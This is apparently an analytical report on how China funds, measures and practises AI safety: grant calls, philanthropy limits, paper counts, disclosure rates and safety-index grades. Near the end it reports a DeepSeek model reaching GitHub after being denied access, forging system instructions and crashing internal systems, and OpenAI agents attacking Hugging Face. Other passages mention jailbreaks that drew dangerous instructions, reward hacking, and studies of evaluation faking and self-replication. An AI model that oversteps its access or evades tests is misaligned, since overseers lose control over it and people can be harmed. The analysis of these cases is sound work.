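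Hunan province comes closer to asking for frontier safety work. Its 2026 application guide for key R&D projects, *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南*, lists the "built-in safety" of large models as a research topic, but in a single line that also covers new network designs, reasoning and multi-agent systems.

Such wording gives researchers a reason to describe their work as trustworthy or secure, but it is harder to tell whether it changes the work itself. A team that already studies jailbreaks could apply for Hunan's funding without changing its plans, and a team that builds industrial chatbots could add a paragraph on safety to its Jiangsu application. To distinguish changes in research from changes in description, an analyst would have to compare what successful and unsuccessful applicants published before and after a call.

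Outsiders can't always read NSFC's calls for proposals. On 30 September 2026, NSFC announced eight new application guides, including one for a joint AI fund with the city of Shenzhen. Applicants have to log in to NSFC's grant system to read them, according to 科学网's *自然科学基金委发布8个项目申请指南* (2026). A count of safety-related calls based on public documents could easily be too low.

### From a call to a paper

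NSFC published the 2025 guide on explainable AI on 24 January 2025 and accepted applications from 1 to 20 March. Applicants wrote their own titles, aims and methods, but had to name the guide topic they were addressing and explain how they would contribute to the plan's central problems. NSFC gave priority to original research, and to new AI methods or new uses of them in science. The funded projects began in January 2026 and run to the end of 2028 or 2029.

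None of the papers in ETO's 2019–2024 count can have come from that call. Even the exploratory grants of 2022 started only in January 2023. The effect of recent calls on Chinese safety research will be measurable only in counts of papers from 2026 and later.

The national AI project gives applicants less freedom. According to the official notice of June 2026, reprinted in 科学网's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项第一批公开项目申报指南发布* (2026), a proposal must cover every target listed for its research direction. A ministry, a provincial government or another approved body must recommend it, and its leader must defend it before a panel of experts. The project office then assesses the work at key stages and uses the results to decide on further support. Experts who helped write the guide can't apply. The notice gives no budget. According to 科学网's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项项目申报指南发布* (2026), the office followed nearly the same procedure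 for its next call, in November 2026.

An earlier draft for the national AI programme, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), named safety and trustworthiness among the bottlenecks to overcome and required "tangible and specific" results. This requirement probably suits work on adversarial attacks better than work on whether models might deceive their developers, because a team can promise to cut an attack's success rate from 40% to 10%, for example, but may not know in advance what it will be able to measure about deception.

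Researchers normally acknowledge their grants at the end of a paper, often by number, so an analyst could in principle trace safety papers back to funding calls. Nobody seems to have done this for Chinese AI safety research, though the method would be fairly simple. An analyst would extract the grant numbers from the papers in Concordia AI's database and look up what each grant was for.

Funding acknowledgements would be better evidence of which funders support the people who write safety papers than of what those funders asked for. A paper on jailbreaks might acknowledge an NSFC grant for computer vision, a provincial talent award and a gift from a company, none of which was meant for safety. Researchers also have an incentive to list a grant that contributed little, because they have to show results for it.

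### Institutes with many tasks

The state also supports research institutes, which can hire staff and buy computers without waiting for a call for grant proposals. Two of them, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), do notable safety work, but safety is not the main purpose of either.

Shanghai AI Lab exists primarily to support China's AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 review of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes. The lab develops the InternLM language models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used model-testing platform that includes some safety tests. It also has a dedicated safety programme, which helps explain its large share of the papers in Concordia's database.

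BAAI also trains large models, including Emu3.5, and tests models on its own platform, FlagEval. Its main contribution to safety is probably bringing researchers together. It has held safety sessions at its annual conference and helps organise the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements about extreme risks.

Neither institute seems to publish a separate safety budget. Safety's share of the total would also be hard to estimate, because the same engineers may build and test a new model on the same computers.

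China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe it as a coalition of existing organisations, including BAAI and Tsinghua. They found few signs that it tests models itself, and its main job is to represent China abroad. Listing it alongside its members as a separate state-funded safety body would count them twice.

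### The argument that money is the main constraint

In October 2026, Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is a lack of resources, not ideology. He had met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on safety full-time but could find few jobs outside poorly funded doctoral programmes. He wrote that independent safety groups have "basically no money".

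American safety groups have relied heavily on a few rich donors such as Dustin Moskovitz. China has 539 billionaires, and Corvino asks why none has funded safety work in the same way. He first points to the Charity Law of 2016, which requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. The law now also requires charitable work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party, a requirement added in a 2023 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Corvino argues that the system steers donors towards causes the state approves of. In 2023, health and education received 62% of donations in China. Companies gave 77% of the total, while in the United States individuals gave 67%.

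A second law, also from 2016, limits funding from abroad. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or run temporary activities through a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. According to research by Shawn Shieh that Corvino cites, many Chinese nonprofits received 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad before the law, and 80% to 90% from within China in the years after it.

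Corvino estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and he expects more than $1 billion by 2027 if Anthropic and OpenAI go public and enrich their staff. He thinks Chinese state institutes can't fully replace this kind of funding because they are more hierarchical, whereas a small nonprofit can let a young researcher spend years on an idea that no government or company yet takes seriously.

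State funding rules limit the grants open to independent researchers. The major research plan on explainable AI run by the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) excludes postdoctoral researchers, students and anyone without a registered host institution. NSFC's general rules for 2026 (*申请规定*) let researchers who don't work for a registered institution apply for two kinds of ordinary grant, but only if one agrees to host them.

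### Can donations and state funding be compared?

Corvino's estimate of $250 million to $600 million covers all Western AI safety philanthropy for a year. NSFC's figure of about $7 million covers one funding call, spread over three or four years, with much of the money going to other subjects. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show how far China is behind.

Grant totals also leave out much of what the Chinese state pays for. A key support project of 3 million yuan over four years provides about $104,000 a year. If the university spent another $150,000 a year on the professor's salary, doctoral students and computing, the grant would be only about two-fifths of the total support. State laboratories can also provide computing directly. Peng Cheng Lab supplies it for a range of research topics, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Wages also differ, so a sum that pays one researcher in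 San Francisco may pay several in Beijing.

On the Western side, the estimate leaves out government grants and companies' own spending. The US National Science Foundation gave Indiana University $1.18 million to find weaknesses such as backdoors in open models that scientists use, according to *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* (2026). A British government call, UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers £12.05 million, all for research on explainable AI. At $1.30 to the pound, this is about twice the value of NSFC's 2025 call, but the two amounts are not fully comparable because British grants usually include staff time and overheads.

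A complete comparison would need state grants, institute budgets, company spending and donations for both countries, adjusted for wages. The Chinese figures for safety aren't public. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but EconoTimes notes that this total doesn't show how much went to AI safety, and that there is no available figure for what independent groups receive. "Basically no money" may well be right, but it is one informed writer's judgement. Concordia AI's newsletter also discussed AI safety funding on 15 October, ten days after Corvino's article.

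The total for scientific research, about $2 billion, suggests that law is only part of the explanation. An eighth of it would match the low end of Corvino's estimate for the West. A Chinese billionaire could probably donate to a safety laboratory at Tsinghua without much legal difficulty. If few do, donors' interests must matter too, although those interests may reflect what the government encourages.

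A lack of donations has not stopped technical research. Concordia counted about 36 frontier safety papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, and 20 of the 28 main research groups it identified were at universities. Corvino's argument is strongest for independent organisations and the careers they could offer, and much weaker as an explanation for how many papers China produces.

Money and priorities are hard to separate in state-funded research. NSFC had at least 48 million yuan for its 2025 call and chose to spend some of it on rare diseases and structural materials. It could have added a topic on alignment if it had wanted to fund that work.

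### A minimum share for safety

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua co-wrote it with a mostly Western group. Xue is an adviser to China's State Council.

Whether a funder met that target would depend heavily on the definition of safety. Under a broad definition, NSFC could argue that most of its plan for explainable AI qualifies, since the plan aims to improve robustness and explainability. If only alignment, attacks and dangerous capabilities counted, none of the topics in the 2025 call would qualify. Jiangsu could also use a broad definition to count its industrial language models, because the guide calls them safe and controllable. To prevent funders from relabelling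 other work as safety, a rule would have to specify which topics qualify and require funders to publish how much they spend on each.

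## What publication counts say about Chinese commitment to safety

By mid-2026 Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 frontier safety papers a month, far more than in 2023. But Chinese companies seldom publish safety results for the models they release. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Nine (1.1%) had results by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813, and Reuters does not explain the status of the other 13.

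Universities and state institutes write most of the papers, while SemiAnalysis looked only at companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. Because the two measures cover mostly different organisations, neither the papers nor the missing results are enough to show whether China as a whole is committed to AI safety.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis searched model cards (short documents that describe a model), launch notes and technical reports. It counted a result only if the developer gave a figure or a substantive finding for a named model, on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. General claims did not count. For example, DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this is not a result for any particular model, as the news site Arab48 explains.

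SemiAnalysis also did not extend a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. Suppose a company releases a model in six sizes, each as a base model and as a chatbot, and publishes jailbreak tests for the largest chatbot. It has results for one of its 12 releases, or 8%. A company that released only the largest chatbot would score 100% for publishing the same tests. Companies also differ in how they name versions, so SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank them on safety.

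Minor variants can't account for most of the missing results. Even if each of the 31 results represented ten releases, they would cover only 310 of the 857, or 36%. The sample includes 116 research models, but leaving them out would raise the share with results to at most 4.2%. A breakdown by year would be more useful, because an average since 2021 could hide recent improvement.

The search apparently covered only developers' own documents, so it would have missed tests by outsiders, such as Shanghai AI Lab's results for eight Chinese models in 2025. It also could not find tests that companies keep private, and companies do write safety reports that the public never sees. To register a product with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, a company must submit a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. There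 have been more than 6,000 filings. Alibaba has 67 products and algorithms on the register, and DeepSeek has three.

Those assessments may contain little about catastrophic risks. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the standard's training data rules as focused on content control, with several rounds of filtering for illegal material.

Reuters gives no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some major models. But nobody seems to have applied SemiAnalysis's rules to all the smaller models that American companies release, so the American percentages might be low too.

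The Indian Express reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how SemiAnalysis treated variants. The standard is demanding, since a developer that published results on only two of the three would not meet it. But the finding concerns the models that matter most, and it is stronger evidence of a gap in company practice than the 3.6% figure.

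### Whose commitment, and to what

"Commitment" could mean that researchers are interested in safety, that companies practise it, or that the state makes it a priority. In each case, an analyst can measure the money and effort people put in, what they produce, or what changes as a result.

| | Input | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Time spent on safety instead of other subjects | Papers, software and benchmarks | Developers use the methods |
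| Companies | Safety staff and computing power for tests | Published test results and safety policies | Models are harder to misuse, and companies hold back risky ones |
| The state | Grants and institute budgets | Laws, standards and official tests | Developers change what they build or release |

A paper count measures researchers' output and is fair evidence of the work they put in. It is very weak evidence of companies' commitment to safety, because a company can test every model without publishing anything, or publish safety papers and still release untested models. Papers from state institutes are indirect evidence of the state's priorities.

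SemiAnalysis measured companies' output, but a published result can show that a model is unsafe. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's own technical papers show that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Publishing such a figure discloses a weakness, but users are no safer until the company fixes it.

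Lingua Sinica's own tests come closer to measuring effect. Its researchers used a simple jailbreak, like those people had tried on ChatGPT three years earlier, to get dangerous instructions from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. The tests were informal, with no success rates, and the models date from 2025. But the tests show that two leading Chinese companies had not fixed a well-known weakness while Chinese universities were publishing heavily on jailbreaks.

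### The case for reading commitment from the counts

Skilled machine learning researchers are scarce, and one who spends a year studying deception in AI models could have spent it making models more capable. Safety's share of a country's AI papers is a better sign of such choices than the number of safety papers. In China, that share more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, according to data from the Emerging Technology Observatory.

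The choice of subject is also relevant to commitment, because researchers who only wanted more publications could have found easier subjects. The Cognitive Revolution describes Chinese safety papers as close counterparts of Western ones. It pairs the Fudan study of self-replication with Palisade Research's work, and *Evaluation Faking*, a 2025 Chinese paper, with Anthropic's research on whether models know they are being tested.

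State-backed institutes do some of this work. Officials may not have asked for studies of loss of control, but they have let the institutes carry them out and present them publicly. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, described a single process for testing a model's capabilities, safety and behaviour as an agent throughout development. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, who attended, concluded that the lab no longer treats safety mainly as content moderation or compliance (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

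Paper counts also leave out what some researchers write outside academic journals and conferences. In September 2026 Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, published an article in *Study Times*, a newspaper that the Communist Party's Central Party School publishes for officials. He argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until people can guarantee control of it, and warned of a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks many of these ideas will be new to the newspaper's readers. Such an article adds little to a scientist's publication record, so it is better evidence of conviction than another conference paper.

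### The case against

Researchers can also have career reasons for writing safety papers. The subject is popular, its papers are cited more on average than other AI papers, and some experiments are quick. A doctoral student who writes a jailbreak paper every three months adds eight papers to the count in two years. Another who spends those two years learning how to detect deception and writes one paper adds only one, but may care more about safety and have given up more to study it.

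Other papers count as safety research but mainly help companies build better products. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably. According to Colville, the team concluded that reward hacking is an "inevitable consequence" of prolonged training towards an imperfect goal. Like Xiaomi, Alibaba has a commercial reason to solve this problem, whether or not it cares about safety. The research may still make agents safer, but that doesn't make it a sign of commitment to safety.

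Developers may also ignore what academics find. Triolo saw little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results automatically affect regulators' decisions. The lab builds its own models, which gives competitors a reason to refuse it access to theirs.

Nobody seems to have measured how often Chinese developers adopt published safety research. An analyst could choose 100 papers at random from Concordia AI's database and look for their methods in the nine companies' technical reports. This would probably underestimate adoption, because companies don't describe everything they use, but it would measure the research's effect much better than a paper count would.

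The use of scarce talent on safety research is convincing evidence of commitment when researchers study difficult subjects such as loss of control, but weak evidence when they write another jailbreak paper. An analyst can't tell from either kind of paper whether companies act on the research.

### Safety as compliance

Alvin Wang Graylin, also of the Asia Society, attended the same conference and thought less highly of the companies than Triolo did of the institutes. Graylin and colleagues report that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. The developers follow the government's rules, which they already find burdensome, and give little attention to loss of control.

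This evidence comes from private conversations, and Graylin does not say how many developers he spoke to. Several argued that American limits on chip sales leave them with less computing power for safety tests, but they had an interest in saying so because they want the limits lifted. They had no obvious reason to make themselves look indifferent to safety, so the finding about compliance is more credible.

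When Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of complying with at least half a dozen sets of AI rules, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). The warning is weaker evidence of Zhipu's attitude, since companies selling shares routinely list anything that might hurt profits.

Voluntary commitments have had little visible effect. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments similar to those that developers from several countries had made at the Seoul summit. DeepSeek signed, but was not among the companies that renewed and slightly expanded the commitments in July 2025. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in the AI Frontiers article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled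 theirs. They called the testing at Shanghai AI Lab and similar institutions a promising signal, but concluded that China gives frontier safety a lower priority than AI development and economic growth.

### An independent comparison of companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly has outside experts grade AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers, including Zeng Yi, graded nine companies in six areas. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

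| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | No |

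The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American-owned ones 1.78. That gap is about half the one between Anthropic and xAI, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to its safety practice.

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms. These results are what one would expect if Chinese companies mostly do what their regulators require, because those regulators concentrate on harmful content. The institute similarly attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation, and describes relying on the government for protection against extreme risks as "complete passivity".

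The index partly measures openness. The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 things the reviewers consider. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but a secretive company with good practices would score badly.

Between the December 2025 edition and this one, the overall grades of Z.ai and DeepSeek fell and Alibaba's stayed at D−, while the number of Chinese frontier safety papers kept growing. Some of the fall may come from two new indicators, on military use and major incidents. But there is no sign in these grades that the growth in research improved company practice over those months.

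### What compliance says about the state

If companies do mainly what the law requires, their behaviour is better evidence of the state's priorities than of their own. Reviewers for the 2025 index praised China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. They thought these rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

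The state's stated concerns have since broadened and moved closer to those of safety researchers. In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, which promises better risk monitoring and safety oversight, AI Safety in China reported. A new version of the national AI safety framework, published on 14 September 2026, warns that models might deceive testers, hide their capabilities or obtain resources without permission. However, SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities, and that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

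### The same tests for Western laboratories

Western companies also publish safety research for reasons other than commitment to safety. It can help them recruit researchers and reassure customers, and some of it improves their products. Their publication counts are no better a guide to their conduct. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near dangerous limits. The institute gave no company a grade above D+ for its plans to control the most advanced systems.

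The three leading Western companies publish more about their tests than Chinese companies do, and they have disclosed incidents without a general legal duty to do so. But voluntary disclosure has limits. Colville notes that the public first learned from Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform, that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.ai took down its public list of software vulnerabilities that its model had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

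Some Chinese developers have still been frank about failures. DeepSeek reported that a model reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. Such a report might not count as a safety result under SemiAnalysis's rules, which seem to focus on harmful output, misuse and dangerous capabilities.

Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of its commitment than papers or disclosures. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 developers judged some models too consequential to release without strong restrictions, and in October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed cyber offence in Kimi. Such restrictions can lose a company customers, but the company may also impose them to avoid lawsuits or new laws.
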